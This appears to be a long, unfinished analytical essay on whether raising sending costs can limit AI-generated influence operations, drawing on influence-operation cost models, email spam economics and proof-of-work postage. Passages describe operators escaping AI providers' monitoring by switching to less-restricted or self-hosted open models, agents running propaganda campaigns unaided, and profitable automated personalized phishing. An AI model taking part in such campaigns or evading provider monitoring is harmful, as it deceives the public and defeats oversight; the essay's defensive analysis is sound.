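# Can raising the cost of sending restore defences against mass AI-generated persuasion?

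## The costs of sending a message, and the one AI removed

A sending cost is anything a person gives up to send someone a message, such as the time spent writing, the price of a stamp or the trouble of opening an account. The higher the cost, the fewer messages are worth sending. A letter to a newspaper takes an evening, so few people write one about a subject they don't care about. Emailing a stranger takes almost no money or effort, and for decades inboxes have filled with advertising that few recipients wanted.

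Mass persuasion means sending many messages, often through many accounts, to change what people believe or do. Advertisers, charities and political parties do this openly. An influence operation is an organised campaign of mass persuasion that hides who is behind it, such as a state agency running several hundred social media accounts under the names of invented citizens. Such an agency once had to pay people to write the posts. Large language models, programs that produce fluent text on request, now write them for a small fraction of a cent each. This has revived an old proposal to make sending harder or more expensive by other means. A platform can require money for each message, a few seconds of the sender's computer time, the answer to a puzzle, a working phone number, or proof of identity. These requirements are usually called friction. Whether friction can limit mass persuasion as the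 cost of writing once did depends on which costs remain now that writing is nearly free, and on who bears them.

### What one delivered message costs

The cost of a delivered message, c, has three parts:

c = g + a/L + d

The generation cost, g, is the cost of writing one message. An account costs a to obtain, and its lifetime, L, is the number of messages it delivers before the platform removes or hides it, so the account cost per message is a/L. For example, a $1 account that delivers 100 messages adds one cent to the cost of each. Any charge per message, such as postage or the fee for a text, is d, which is zero on email and most social platforms. The delivery cost, a/L + d, is the total cost of getting a finished message to a recipient.

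A sender who cares only about the return keeps going as long as

s × q × v > c

where s is the chance that the recipient sees the message, q is the chance that a person who sees it is persuaded, and v is what one persuaded person is worth to the sender. The left-hand side is the break-even cost: the cost per message above which the campaign is no longer worth running to its sender. For someone selling pills, v is the profit on a sale. For a political campaign it is the worth of a vote or a changed mind, which is much harder to price.

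Suppose a sale brings in $20 and a message costs a hundredth of a cent. One buyer among 200,000 recipients would cover the cost. At 44 cents a message, the sender would need one buyer in 45. If each of the 200,000 recipients spends two seconds seeing and deleting the message, they lose 111 hours in total, but the sender doesn't count that loss when deciding whether to send. So when the cost per message falls, volume rises until something other than the sender's budget limits it.

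The rule is a simplification, because s and q both shrink as a campaign grows. The hundredth message to the same person persuades less than the first, and a platform that notices a flood of similar posts shows them to fewer people. Both can also be close to zero from the start. In 2026 the social platform X announced that it had found a Chinese bot farm of 200,000 accounts, 200 of which were posting attacks on American data centres. According to The Next Web's *X said Chinese bots fuelled the data centre backlash. A researcher checked*, Darren Linvill of Clemson University searched for the accounts and found 59 of them, with 90 posts and no engagement. A campaign like that fails the rule at any positive cost, but whoever ran it sent the messages anyway, so not every propagandist weighs the cost against the return.

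### Writing by hand and by machine in 2023

The standard baseline for g comes from *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (Musser, 2023), which models what short social media posts cost a propagandist. For human writers, the cost per post is the hourly wage divided by the number of posts written per hour. Musser took both figures from press reporting on Russian operations. The Internet Research Agency, the St Petersburg company that ran fake accounts aimed at foreign audiences, advertised jobs in 2014 and 2015 that paid the equivalent of $2.86 to $9.53 an hour. Its Twitter staff had a quota of five or six tweets an hour. In 2022, a newspaper reporter applied for a job at another operation, Cyber Front Z, that paid $1.41 to $2.78 an hour for a heavier quota of 200 comments a shift.

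The lowest wage at the fastest pace gives a cost of $0.06 a post, and the highest wage at the slowest pace gives $1.91. Musser sampled evenly from the wage and pace ranges and got an expected cost of $0.44. The range of costs is wide because the evidence is only a handful of news reports and job advertisements from one country, and the estimate may not apply to operations elsewhere.

Musser assumed that a machine-written post is about 40 tokens long, where a token is a word or part of one. GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, cost $0.00006 per output token, or $0.0024 a post. The company Cohere charged a quarter of that. Musser raised the top of the cost range to $0.024 a post to allow for operators who run a model on their own hardware. That is still less than half the cost of the cheapest human-written post.

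Musser did not expect most campaigns to run without people, though. The more realistic arrangement in 2023 was a team in which the model drafts and a person approves, so labour stays in the bill. Let w be the hourly wage, r the number of posts a person writes in an hour, k how many times faster a person checks a draft than writes one, u the share of drafts good enough to use, and m the model's charge per draft. The team beats hand-writing when

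(w/(k × r) + m) / u < w/r

Because m is tiny compared with the wage, the condition reduces to k > 1/u. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023) had already stated in words that checking must be faster than writing by a factor greater than the number of drafts a person reads to find one usable post. If three drafts in four are usable, a checker needs to be only just over a third faster than a writer.

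Musser let k vary between 2 and 10, based on studies of programmers using coding assistants, which are a loose analogy for propaganda. On average, the model starts to save money once about 25% of its drafts are usable, with a 95% interval from 12% to 51%, and nearly all of that uncertainty comes from k. At 75% usable, the operator saves over two-thirds of the cost of each post, or about $3 million over ten million posts. The largest saving Musser reports for a highly reliable model is 70%. Ten million posts is a realistic volume for a state. Musser estimated from Twitter's data releases, which cover 2018 to 2021 with long gaps, that Serbia, Saudi Arabia and Turkey had each passed it, although some of the traffic was crude automation such as scheduled Quran verses.

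The paper also tests friction at an earlier stage, when the messages are written. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can monitor requests and cut off customers who mass-produce propaganda. Musser assumed that getting back in takes the operator between half an hour and two hours of a worker's time, which costs $6.84 on average. If the company catches one output in a thousand, that adds less than a cent per draft and changes little. The company would have to catch about one output in 25 to push the operator all the way back to writing by hand.

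That result assumes the operator has no alternative to the monitored model. Open models, which anyone can download and run unobserved, greatly weaken it. Once an open model performs 90% as well, monitoring can add less than $250,000 to the cost of a ten-million-post campaign, or 2.5 cents a post, because the operator would switch models if it added more. Musser gives a higher figure, $740,000, for a monitored model with 75% usable drafts and an open one with 70%. That looks too high, since the paper's own inequality yields about $100,000 for the same pair. Either amount is small compared with a saving of about 30 cents a post.

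Operators have since behaved much as the model predicts. In *Digital Yard Signs* (2024), Linvill and Patrick Warren described a network of at least 686 accounts on X that used language models to reply to real users' posts about American elections. The network switched from ChatGPT to Dolphin, a model with fewer content restrictions, in June 2024, according to Axios' *AI is already making it easier to spread election lies* (2024). The security company Recorded Future reported in *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* that the Russian network CopyCop runs uncensored versions of Meta's open Llama 3 models on its own machines instead of relying on Western AI providers. Two networks are a small sample, and either may have had other reasons to switch, but neither found it hard.

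### Prices in late 2026

Since Musser wrote, the price of generating a post has fallen by about two orders of magnitude. In July 2026 OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, its cheapest model at the time, by roughly 80%, to $1.20 per million output tokens; Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) mentions pressure from cheaper Chinese open models. By September OpenAI listed its successor, GPT-6 Luna, at $0.50. A 40-token post at that rate costs $0.00002, 120 times less than Musser's GPT-4 post. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 and Meta's Muse Ember cost the same as Luna, as Willison (2026) noted in November. Models that others can host are about as cheap. DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* lists V4 Flash, a Chinese open model, at $0.66 per million output tokens outside peak hours, or $0.00003 a post. The strongest models on general sale, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, cost $40 per million, so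 even a post from one of those costs less than a GPT-4 post did in 2023.

A 120-fold drop in about three years is close to fivefold a year. That is at the slow end of the range in *How persistent is the inference cost burden*, where Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given capability falls very roughly five to ten times a year. Epoch AI's earlier analysis of six benchmarks found falls of 9 to 900 times a year, depending on the task. Whatever the right rate, g has little further to fall before it stops mattering.

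Forty tokens undercounts the job. Willison warns that price per token is a poor guide now that many models produce long stretches of hidden reasoning before they answer, which the customer also pays for. A bot that replies to strangers also has to read its own instructions and the post it is answering. With 1,000 tokens of reading and 500 of reasoning, each reply costs $0.00037 on GPT-6 Luna and about three cents on Claude Fable 5.2. Three cents is no longer negligible, so generation cost still matters to an operator who wants the best available prose for every reply, though it is almost nothing for one who is content with a small model.

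The cost of human review matters more than any of these prices. Suppose a human-written post costs $0.44, as Musser estimates, a person checks drafts six times as fast as they write, and three in four drafts are usable. Checking then costs about ten cents in labour per usable post, even if tokens are free. Generation cost collapses only when a person no longer checks every post. In 2023 Musser thought full automation workable for campaigns of distraction, where the quality of each post hardly matters, but unlikely for most others. The evidence that it is workable is stronger now. USC Viterbi's *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns* (2026) reports that AI agents can coordinate campaigns as well as write posts, without human direction. Spot-checking one post in a hundred would also remove most of the cost, since it adds less than a tenth of a cent to each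 post.

### What is left for friction to act on

Suppose an account costs $0.10, with no charge per message, and delivers 50 messages before the platform removes it. The account then adds $0.002 to the cost of each message, no matter how the operator writes it.

| How the operator writes the post | g | a/L | c | Account's share of c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By hand (Musser's expected cost) | $0.44 | $0.002 | $0.442 | 0.5% |
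| Model drafts, a person checks each one | $0.098 | $0.002 | $0.100 | 2% |
| GPT-4 in 2023, no checking | $0.0024 | $0.002 | $0.0044 | 45% |
| Small model in late 2026, with reading and reasoning | $0.00037 | $0.002 | $0.00237 | 84% |
| Small model in late 2026, 40 tokens only | $0.00002 | $0.002 | $0.00202 | 99% |

For an operator who writes messages by hand, the account is a negligible part of the cost, and doubling its price would make little difference. For an automated operator in 2026, the account is nearly the whole cost. Musser suggests in a footnote that even in manual campaigns, maintaining a large stock of accounts often costs more than the content. The paper leaves out that expense because it considers an operator that already has accounts and is deciding whether to add a model.

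The sender's rule compares the break-even cost with c, which has fallen more than two-hundredfold, so the account's larger share of c in the last column does not show that friction on accounts has become powerful. Suppose one message in ten gets seen, one viewer in a thousand is persuaded, and a persuaded person is worth $50 to the sender. The break-even cost is then half a cent per message. Hand-writing and checked drafts both cost far more than that, while all three automated versions are profitable. If the price of an account rises to 20 cents, the GPT-4 campaign loses money at $0.0064 a message, but the 2026 campaigns remain profitable at a little over $0.004. Stopping them takes an account price of about 25 cents.

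That is a modest barrier, and it works because the imagined sender was never willing to pay much. Restoring the cost per message of writing by hand is harder. At 50 messages per account, each account would have to cost $22. Faster removal alone would not be enough, because a platform that deleted every ten-cent account after its first message would raise the cost per message only to ten cents.

Some senders were willing to pay for influence operations before machine writing was good enough to help much. Musser cites public contracts under which states paid private firms at least $60 million for such operations between January 2019 and November 2020. Those governments may have overrated what they were buying, since Musser also notes research suggesting that exposure to influence operations has relatively small effects, but they still paid. Friction that adds a cent or two per message will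 hardly deter a sender who used to spend 44 cents. The senders it might stop are those who started because writing became cheap.

Account lifetime is the quantity platforms influence most directly, and it may exceed 50 messages. The 686 accounts in the Clemson study had posted more than 130,000 times since January 2024, about 190 posts each, and were still running when the study was published, so their final lifetimes were longer. At 190 messages, a ten-cent account adds only a twentieth of a cent to each, and an account would have to cost about $84 to restore the cost of writing by hand. The University of Southern California researchers suggested that platforms could find such networks by watching how accounts behave together, for instance whether unconnected accounts push nearly identical narratives, even when each post looks organic. Luceri, one of the researchers, said platforms might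 hold back because removing bots aggressively shrinks the count of active users, on which their business depends.

### Cost asymmetry and headroom

Raising c for everyone is easy, but a useful barrier needs cost asymmetry, which means that it costs a mass sender much more, relative to what sending is worth to them, than it costs an ordinary sender. A charge of one cent per message is the same for everybody, so any asymmetry has to come from how much each sender values a message. The charge stops a pill seller whose messages bring in a hundredth of a cent each, but not a government that values a post at 44 cents. It also costs a volunteer group with 5,000 members $50 every time the group writes to all of them.

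Charging for accounts makes each message more expensive for a campaign than for an honest user, because honest accounts last longer. The size of the gap depends on how quickly the platform removes the campaign's accounts. Someone who keeps a $1 account for years and sends 5,000 messages from it pays 0.02 cents per message. A campaign whose accounts survive for 50 messages pays two cents, 100 times as much. If its accounts survive for 190 messages, it pays about 26 times as much, and if the platform never removes them, the gap disappears.

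Limits on volume need a different measure, headroom, which is the ratio of the sending volume a barrier must stop to the volume honest users need. If a campaign is worth running only at 1,000 messages a day from each account, and the busiest honest user sends 50, the headroom is 20, and a cap of 100 or 200 a day stops the campaign without affecting honest users. If the same campaign is spread over 100 times as many accounts, each sends 10 a day. Headroom is then 0.2, and any cap low enough to constrain the campaign cuts off honest users first. The Clemson network was of this second kind. Its accounts averaged 190 posts over roughly nine months, which is less than one a day, and many retired people with an interest in politics post more than that. Cheap accounts destroy headroom, so a sending limit depends on whatever makes accounts expensive.

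A barrier fails if attackers can pass it cheaply by any route, including paying someone poorer to do the task or stealing someone else's access. A check that takes an honest user a minute may cost a bulk buyer a fraction of a cent. A barrier also fails if honest senders lack the money, time, phone or document it requires. Unless a barrier is sufficiently harder for attackers than for honest senders, raising it drives honest people out sooner. At the lowest wage in Musser's data, $1.41 an hour, a person would have to work more than fifteen hours to pay for the $22 account and be allowed to post.

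## Email spam: what made it pay and what cut its profits

Email spam is a form of mass sending, and outsiders have measured what it earns. Spammers don't publish accounts, and for years estimates of their income were guesswork. In early 2008 a security researcher at IBM claimed that one network, Storm, was making "millions and millions of dollars every day". Later that year a team from the University of California published a measurement.

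### Following the messages from sending to sale

Storm was a botnet, a network of hijacked computers controlled by someone other than their owners. Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues infiltrated it for *Spamalytics* (2008). A handful of master servers supplied instructions, and infected machines called workers requested them and sent the email. Proxies, infected machines that other computers could reach directly, relayed the requests and instructions between the two. Storm automatically turned any reachable machine into a proxy, so the researchers infected eight virtual machines of their own, and 75,869 workers connected to them over the experiment.

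Each order contained a message template, a list of addresses and lists of words that the worker used to make every email slightly different. The researchers replaced the web links in orders as they passed through, so that Storm's spam led to their own harmless copy of the advertised pharmacy. They also added test addresses to the address lists to see which emails got past spam filters. Recipients got no more spam than they would have otherwise.

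The copy worked like the real shop until the customer pressed "Checkout", when it returned an error. The researchers counted each attempt to check out as a sale, though nobody paid. They also had to separate customers from the software security companies use to visit links in spam. Machines they identified as automated made 87% of the page requests.

| Stage of the pharmacy campaign | Number | Share of emails sent |
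|---|---|---|
| Emails sent | 347,590,389 | 100% |
| Accepted by the recipient's mail server (estimate) | 82,700,000 | 23.8% |
| Visits to the shop | 10,522 | 0.003% |
| Attempts to buy | 28 | 0.000008% |

Over the campaign's 26 days, one in every 12.4 million emails led to a sale. The 28 customers' baskets came to $2,731.88, or just under $98 each, and all but one wanted male-enhancement products.

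### What a message was worth

That is $7.86 of revenue per million emails, or less than a thousandth of a cent each. The sender probably received only part of this. Spammers of this kind usually advertised for an affiliate programme, which ran the shop, took the payment, shipped the goods and paid a commission to whoever brought the customer. If the commission was half the revenue, the sender received about $3.90 per million emails.

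Anecdotal reports at the time put the retail price of sending spam at just under $80 per million emails. At that price, hiring a botnet for this campaign would have cost more than $25,000 to sell $2,700 of pills. Kanich and colleagues calculated that retail delivery would have had to be 20 times cheaper to make sense, yet Storm went on sending pharmacy spam.

Their explanation was that Storm's owners were selling the pills themselves and so didn't pay the retail price for sending. Storm also sent emails designed to infect new computers, which only the botnet's owners had a reason to do. The address lists for the infection and pharmacy campaigns had a nearly identical mix of email providers, and both included addresses that Storm had copied from victims' hard drives. The smaller campaigns that Storm carried showed neither pattern, so outside customers may have paid for those. If the inference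 is right, sending cost the owners roughly the wages of two or three good programmers. But the inference rests on a retail price that nobody had checked. A botnet's owners might have given a large customer a steep discount, although 95% seems unlikely.

The researchers worked with about 1.5% of Storm. Scaling up, they estimated that the pharmacy campaign brought in around $7,000 a day, or $9,500 a day while it was active. Sending all year at the active rate would have earned roughly $3.5 million. They called the assumption behind this annual figure "admittedly dangerous" and strongly warned against applying their conversion rates elsewhere. Chance alone could easily have produced 19 or 40 sales instead of 28, putting revenue between about $5 and $11 per million emails. A different product or botnet might fall well outside that range. Three years later, *Show Me the Money*, by much of the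 same team, still described outsiders' knowledge of spam orders and prices as "poor at best".

Even with that uncertainty, a small charge would probably have made the campaign unprofitable. A thousandth of a cent per email comes to $10 per million emails, which is more than the campaign's revenue per million and well over twice the likely commission. Someone who sends 50 emails a day would pay 18 cents a year. This is why proposals to require a stamp or some computer time for each email are appealing, though the charge has to fall on the spammer and not on the owner of the hijacked computer. Paper advertising cost at least 25 cents an item in the estimates Kanich and colleagues cite, so a paper mailing that sold as rarely as Storm's would have cost about $3 million per customer.

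### Three banks

A spammer who sells things also has to collect the money. In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues tried to identify everything a spam business needs between the click and the delivery, and which part would be hardest to replace. They collected nearly a billion links from three months of spam and used software to visit the sites behind them. About 365 million of the links led to just 45 programmes and shop brands selling drugs, replica luxury goods or pirated software.

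A single sale could involve many suppliers. In one example, an email from a botnet called Grum advertised Viagra and linked to a Russian domain name. A machine in China translated the name into an address, a machine in Brazil served the shop's website, and the payment page came from Turkey. The customer's money went to a bank in Azerbaijan, and the pills arrived from Chennai ten days later.

To find the banks, the researchers tried to place 120 orders, each with a different prepaid Visa card, and arranged for the cards' issuer to tell them which bank had requested each payment. Of these orders, 76 reached authorisation, and they went through only 13 banks. When shops are weighted by how much spam advertised them, three banks handled payment for over 95% of the goods, and Azerigazbank in Azerbaijan alone handled more than 60%. Those shares assume that every site belonging to a programme used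 the same bank. The test orders supported this assumption with two exceptions, but 76 orders are a small sample for drawing conclusions about 365 million links.

A choke point is a resource that many attackers need and few suppliers provide. Banks were a choke point more because they were hard to replace than because they were few. Web addresses and hosting were also concentrated, and one Russian company had registered almost 40% of the domains. But a new domain cost under a dollar in bulk, and a thousand hijacked computers in Asia cost $5 to $10. Opening a new merchant account, which a business needs to accept cards, took at least five days even through the least strict middlemen, who kept part of the takings as security. Few banks wanted such customers at all. The researchers kept placing orders over the next four months and saw many programmes change bank, but only one of the banks was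 new to them.

They suggested that American banks that issue cards could refuse payments to the banks on the list. A few undercover purchases would update the list faster than sellers could open new accounts.

### What happened when the card networks acted

The industry instead complained to the sellers' banks. From late 2010 brand owners, card networks and the White House agreed on a procedure. A brand owner buys a counterfeit from a site, the card network works out which bank took the payment, and the bank must close the seller's account or face fines. In June 2011 Visa also classed online pharmacies as high-risk and raised the requirements for banks that took them on.

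In *Priceless* (2012), McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues followed 25 pharmacy programmes and 15 sellers of pirated software over two years. They placed 429 successful orders and learned from brand owners and financial companies when complaints had reached particular accounts. All but a handful of these accounts disappeared within 30 days. Whenever a seller stopped using an account, the researchers looked at what happened to the next order.

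| Next order after an account went out of use | Pharmacies, no complaint | Pharmacies, complaint | Software, no complaint | Software, complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 49 | 3 | 18 | 2 |
| Went through a different bank | 66 | 25 | 18 | 8 |
| No order succeeded again | 26 | 4 | 8 | 6 |
| Total accounts | 141 | 32 | 44 | 16 |

Complaints pushed sellers to change banks. Across pharmacies and software sellers combined, 69% of the next orders after a complaint went through a different bank, compared with 45% when there was no complaint. It is much less clear that complaints stopped pharmacies from selling. Only four of 32 pharmacy accounts with a complaint were followed by no further successful order, a lower share than among accounts without one. For software, the share was six of 16, about twice the share without a complaint, but six is a small number.

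There is better evidence on the software sellers. One large manufacturer pursued every programme, and then every new account each programme opened. In late November 2011 one programme, OEMPay, told its advertisers that its bank had stopped working and that it was closing while it looked for another. A forum member announced the end of the trade, and a week later another post reported that all the software programmes had closed. McCoy and colleagues attribute this to the manufacturer's persistence. Most pharmacies found another bank, because complaints against them were more scattered and their business was larger and more profitable.

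Moving to another bank was still expensive. Banks that accept high-risk sellers commonly hold back 10% of revenue for three to six months to cover refunds, and a seller who loses the account can lose that money, in many cases more than $1 million. The test purchase that starts the process of closing an account costs a few tens of dollars. A charge per email can't create this asymmetry, because every email user would pay it, while the money held back comes only from the seller's income. Lawful online pharmacies probably also found it harder to get accounts.

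The sellers tried several ways round it:

- Fourteen pharmacy programmes began telephoning new customers before taking payment, and some asked for a driving licence or a prescription to keep out undercover buyers. Honest customers gave up too. One advertiser said only about 10% of his orders were going through.
- Two software programmes stopped selling the products of the company that was complaining, which left it no grounds to complain, and kept their accounts.
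- Others disguised the payments. When the study began, sellers labelled close to 90% of pharmacy transactions correctly; by its last two months, about 70% carried a false label such as cosmetics or groceries. One software seller took payments through the account of a Spanish car-rental agency.
- Some tried PayPal, Western Union or Bitcoin. The software sellers who turned to PayPal and Bitcoin did badly, because customers expected to pay by card.

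In the first of these, the sellers made buying harder for their own customers and lost most of the affected sales. An advertiser for the pharmacies complained in March 2012 that Visa was "burning us with napalm".

### Filters, blocklists and the price of reaching an inbox

Banks act at the end of the chain, while filters act at the start and raise the cost of each delivered message by blocking some attempts. If an attempt costs e and a share p of attempts reaches an inbox, each delivered message costs e/p on average.

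Kanich and colleagues could estimate p from their test accounts. Gmail put 0.00683% of Storm's pharmacy emails in the inbox, about one in 14,600, and Yahoo about one in 58,000. Hotmail let none through. A commercial filter in the researchers' department, on a slightly permissive setting, passed one in 760. These results cover one campaign over a few weeks, and the team warned against using them to rank the services. But at the retail price of $80 per million attempts, each message that reached a Gmail inbox cost $1.17, more than twice Musser's estimate for writing a propaganda post by hand.

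Filtering raises the cost of each delivered message only if attempts cost something. Spammers who owned their botnet paid almost nothing per attempt (e), so even after dividing by a small delivery rate (p), the cost per delivered message stayed low. A campaign can therefore survive a filter that stops nearly all of its email. For the same reason, filtering and charging for email would have strengthened each other. With a fee of a thousandth of a cent per attempt, a sender like Storm would pay nearly 15 cents for each message that reached a Gmail inbox, while an honest sender, whose email nearly always arrives, would still pay about a thousandth of a cent.

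Blocklists identify spam by the sending machine instead of the message. They list internet addresses that have recently sent spam, and mail servers that use a list refuse email from those addresses. Of the Storm workers that reported on their deliveries, 81% appeared on one widely used list. Most of these were listed before Kanich and colleagues saw them receive any instructions, and half of the others were added within an hour and a half. This left the large mail providers well protected, but the researchers found many smaller domains that seemed to have no effective defence.

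Spammers adapted to both blocklists and filters. When blocklists made their own servers useless, they began sending from other people's computers, and that demand helped create the large botnets. When filters began to recognise repeated text, they wrote software that varied every message. They also sent more, since the cheapest way to get past a filter that stops 99 emails in 100 is to send 100 times as many. By 2008 spammers were sending an estimated 120 billion or more emails a day. Users never saw most of them because of filters, but someone still had to run the servers that received and discarded them.

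### Making senders identify themselves

A blocklist is less useful if spammers can pretend to be somebody else, and email originally did nothing to prevent that. Three standards now address this. SPF lets a domain's owner publish which servers may send its email. DKIM attaches a cryptographic signature showing that the domain's owner vouched for the message. DMARC tells the receiving server what to do when these checks fail, and ties them to the address the reader sees. None of them costs anything per message. They let receivers judge a domain by the email its owner authorised, so a spammer can't use a bank's reputation and has to build or buy one.

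In October 2023 Google and Yahoo announced requirements, starting in February 2024, for bulk senders, meaning anyone who sends more than 5,000 emails a day to their users. According to Suped, an email deliverability company, these senders must use all three standards, let readers unsubscribe with one click, and keep the share of recipients who report their email as spam below 0.3%. Morby (2026), in *Email Deliverability*, writes that this was then the biggest change for bulk senders in more than a decade, and that the providers enforced some parts and quietly delayed others. Microsoft now has requirements for bulk senders to Outlook, according to InboxAlly's *What are the 2024 Gmail and Yahoo bulk sender requirements?*, so the three largest consumer services all have them.

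Unauthenticated mail fell sharply after Gmail began requiring authentication, but the published figures don't show how much spam stopped. An earlier Gmail rule requiring some form of authentication from every sender had already cut the unauthenticated messages that users received by 75%, as Google's *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* reported. After the 2024 rules, Google counted a further 65% reduction, or 265 billion fewer unauthenticated messages in 2024, according to Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter*. Valimail, which sells authentication services, also saw 2.5 million domains adopt the standards in the first 60 days of that year. The 265 billion messages include spam that stopped coming, newsletters from companies that had finally set up their servers properly, and presumably spam from senders who did the same.

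A spammer can authenticate a domain bought yesterday, so the rules make a domain something like a social media account, which costs money and can be used only for a limited time. At Storm's revenue per email, a $1 domain has to deliver about 127,000 messages to earn back its price, and the complaint limit is meant to make it unusable long before then. The 5,000-a-day threshold is easier to avoid, because a sender can split a million emails a day among a little over 200 domains for a little over $200. However, each new domain starts with no reputation, and the ordinary filters still apply.

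The main burden on honest senders is effort. Most people never send 5,000 emails in a day, so the rules don't apply to them. A business or charity that does has to set up the standards once and monitor spam complaints. A survey by Mailgun, which sends email for other companies, found that 37% of senders had not heard of the new requirements, but many of those send too little to be covered, and most bulk senders knew about them.

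### AI-written spam

The best evidence on how much spam AI writes comes from a study by Columbia University, the University of Chicago and the email security company Barracuda. According to Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025), language models wrote 51% of spam by April 2025. They wrote 14% of business email compromise attacks, in which a criminal poses as a colleague or supplier to get a senior employee to transfer money. The researchers trained software to recognise AI-written text and estimated its error rate by running it on emails sent before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, when people still wrote nearly all spam. Wang (2025), in *AI Now Powers Over Half of Spam Emails, Columbia Engineering Research Finds*, describes the study as the first academic attempt to measure AI's share of spam.

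The 51% in the title of *AI Now Creates 51% of Spam* (Shein, 2025) is a figure for the typical junk folder, so it is weak evidence about the spam that reaches an inbox. The recipients were mostly in English-speaking countries, where a spammer with poor English has the most to gain from using a language model. The machine-written emails were more formal than human ones and had fewer mistakes, but they were no more urgent. Several looked like rewordings of a single message, which suggests that spammers were testing which version got past filters and drew clicks. Shein reports that Asaf Cidon, one of the professors behind the study, does not think machine-written spam is much to worry about as long as it remains text.

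Digital Watch's *AI-driven scams dominate malicious email campaigns* reports a 2026 estimate by the Catalan Cybersecurity Agency that 82.6% of emails with malicious links contain text, video or voice made with AI. This estimate covers fraud, not ordinary advertising, so it doesn't show growth from 51%.

The share of spam written by AI can rise without the volume of spam rising. According to figures repeated by PowerDMARC, another authentication company, Google's filters were stopping nearly 15 billion unwanted emails a day before the 2024 rules, and 99.9% of spam and phishing. If both figures were right, about 15 million a day got through at Gmail alone.

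Storm's earnings per email help to explain why spammers use models to reword templates. A short text from a small model now costs $0.00002, two and a half times what Storm earned per email, so writing a separate message for every recipient would have lost money. A thousand variants of one template cost two cents, and a spammer can reuse them for millions of recipients.

Personalizing each email is profitable only when a success earns much more than the sale of a box of pills. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (2026) tested personalized phishing on 7,700 people. Software searched the web for each person's email address and wrote a message based on what it found. Almost three times as many people clicked as with generic phishing emails. The generic emails did equally well whether a person or a model wrote them, so the gain came from the personal details.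 Tripling Storm's revenue would still have brought in only about $24 per million emails, while a model that reads a page of background and reasons briefly before writing costs about $370 per million. A phisher who can empty a bank account earns enough from each success to cover that cost. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026) found that fully automated emails did as well as those written by human experts, with 54% of recipients clicking in each case, and that automation made large campaigns up to 50 times more profitable. Defenders gain as well. In a separate test on 381 emails, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model that is now several generations old, detected phishing with 97% accuracy and no false alarms.

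### A persuader has nothing to sell

The payment choke point worked against pill sellers because they need willing customers with credit cards. Some other email schemes don't. Kanich and colleagues mention stock spammers, who buy shares in an obscure company, send out millions of tips and sell when the price rises. Their victims pay through their own brokers, so there is no shop or merchant account to close. In business email compromise, the victim's own bank sends the money. Political persuaders have even less need of card networks, because their readers don't have to send anything back.

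Spammers also get a higher response rate when they ask for less. Storm's infection emails offered a free electronic postcard that came with a program. The researchers found that one email in 265,000 led someone to run it, about 47 times the success rate of the pill emails. Believing a claim or sharing a post is a smaller commitment than running a strange program, though much harder to count.

Spam filters would work better against persuasion than banks would, but they would have less reliable information than they do for spam. Mail providers rely heavily on complaints to judge senders, and almost everyone agrees that unwanted pill advertisements are spam. A reader who likes a political message won't report it, and one who dislikes it may report it even when the sender is a real neighbour.

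Propagandists have paid far more per message than Storm's operators could have. A charge of a thousandth of a cent per email would have made Storm's pharmacy spam unprofitable, but the same charge on a campaign of ten million posts would total only $100. Propagandists paid 44 cents for a hand-written post, roughly 56,000 times what a Storm email brought in.

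## Proof of work: making senders spend computer time

A charge of a thousandth of a cent per email would have made Storm's pharmacy spam unprofitable, but collecting it would have required a payment system that reached every email user. Proof of work replaces the money with computer time. The sender's computer solves a puzzle that takes a while to solve but almost no time to check, and attaches the answer to the message. If each email took ten seconds of computing, someone who sends ten a day would hardly notice, but someone who sends a million would need 116 days of computing for one day's mail.

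### The first puzzles

The idea comes from Dwork and Naor's *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail* (1993), which they presented in 1992 after one of them returned from a short holiday to 241 messages. They didn't want a note between friends to cost as much as a stamp, so they looked for a burden that only bulk senders would feel.

Their puzzle is a calculation with three properties. It is moderately hard to do, it is easy to check, and there is no discount for quantity, so a thousand answers take about a thousand times as much work as one. To send a message m at time t to address d, the sender's computer calculates

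y = f(h(m, t, d))

where h is a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short string that changes unpredictably if the text changes at all, and f is the hard calculation. The recipient's mail program receives y with the message, checks it, and discards the message if the answer is wrong or the time is too far from the present. Because the address goes into the calculation, an answer for one recipient is useless for another.

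One candidate for f was taking a square root modulo a large prime number. Finding the root takes about a thousand multiplications if the prime is 1,024 bits long, but checking it takes only one.

Dwork and Naor intended to spare some senders the computation. Some of their puzzles have a secret shortcut, which a central authority could use to solve them for approved bulk mailers for a fee. Recipients could also keep a list of frequent correspondents whose messages needed no puzzle.

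Adam Back came up with a simpler scheme, Hashcash, independently in 1997, and released software for it. Back (1997), in *hash cash postage implementation*, gave an example in which the recipient was a mail relay called flame:

1. The sender's program writes the date, as the number of days since 1 January 1970, followed by the recipient's name: 09948flame.
2. It adds a number to the end and computes the hash of the whole string.
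3. It compares the result with the hash of 09948flame alone. If the first 17 binary digits match, it has found a valid stamp. If not, it tries another number.

Back's computer succeeded on try 57,450, when it added 356018443. Each binary digit has an even chance of matching, so k digits match once in 2^k tries on average, or once in 131,072 for 17 digits. At 7,274 tries a second, that takes about 18 seconds (the program estimated nine). The recipient needs only a couple of hashes to check the stamp, however many tries it took to find.

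*Hashcash* (Back, 2002) describes a later version in which the sender looks for a hash that begins with k zeros, which halves the work of checking. The recipient's program lists the stamps it has accepted and rejects duplicates. Each stamp includes a date, so the program can delete old ones from the list. An attacker could still spend a year preparing stamps that all become valid on the same day. To prevent this, Back proposed adding a public value that nobody can predict, such as the week's winning lottery numbers.

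Back suggested postage of 20 digits per email and predicted that it would put spammers out of business "overnight". Computing a million such stamps would have taken Back's own computer about four and a half years.

### How hard the puzzle has to be

To be workable, a puzzle must be hard enough to limit spammers but easy enough that honest senders can still send what they need to. Laurie and Clayton, in *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work* (2004), tried to find a difficulty that met both conditions. The figures here come from their revised version, which corrects an arithmetic mistake in the first.

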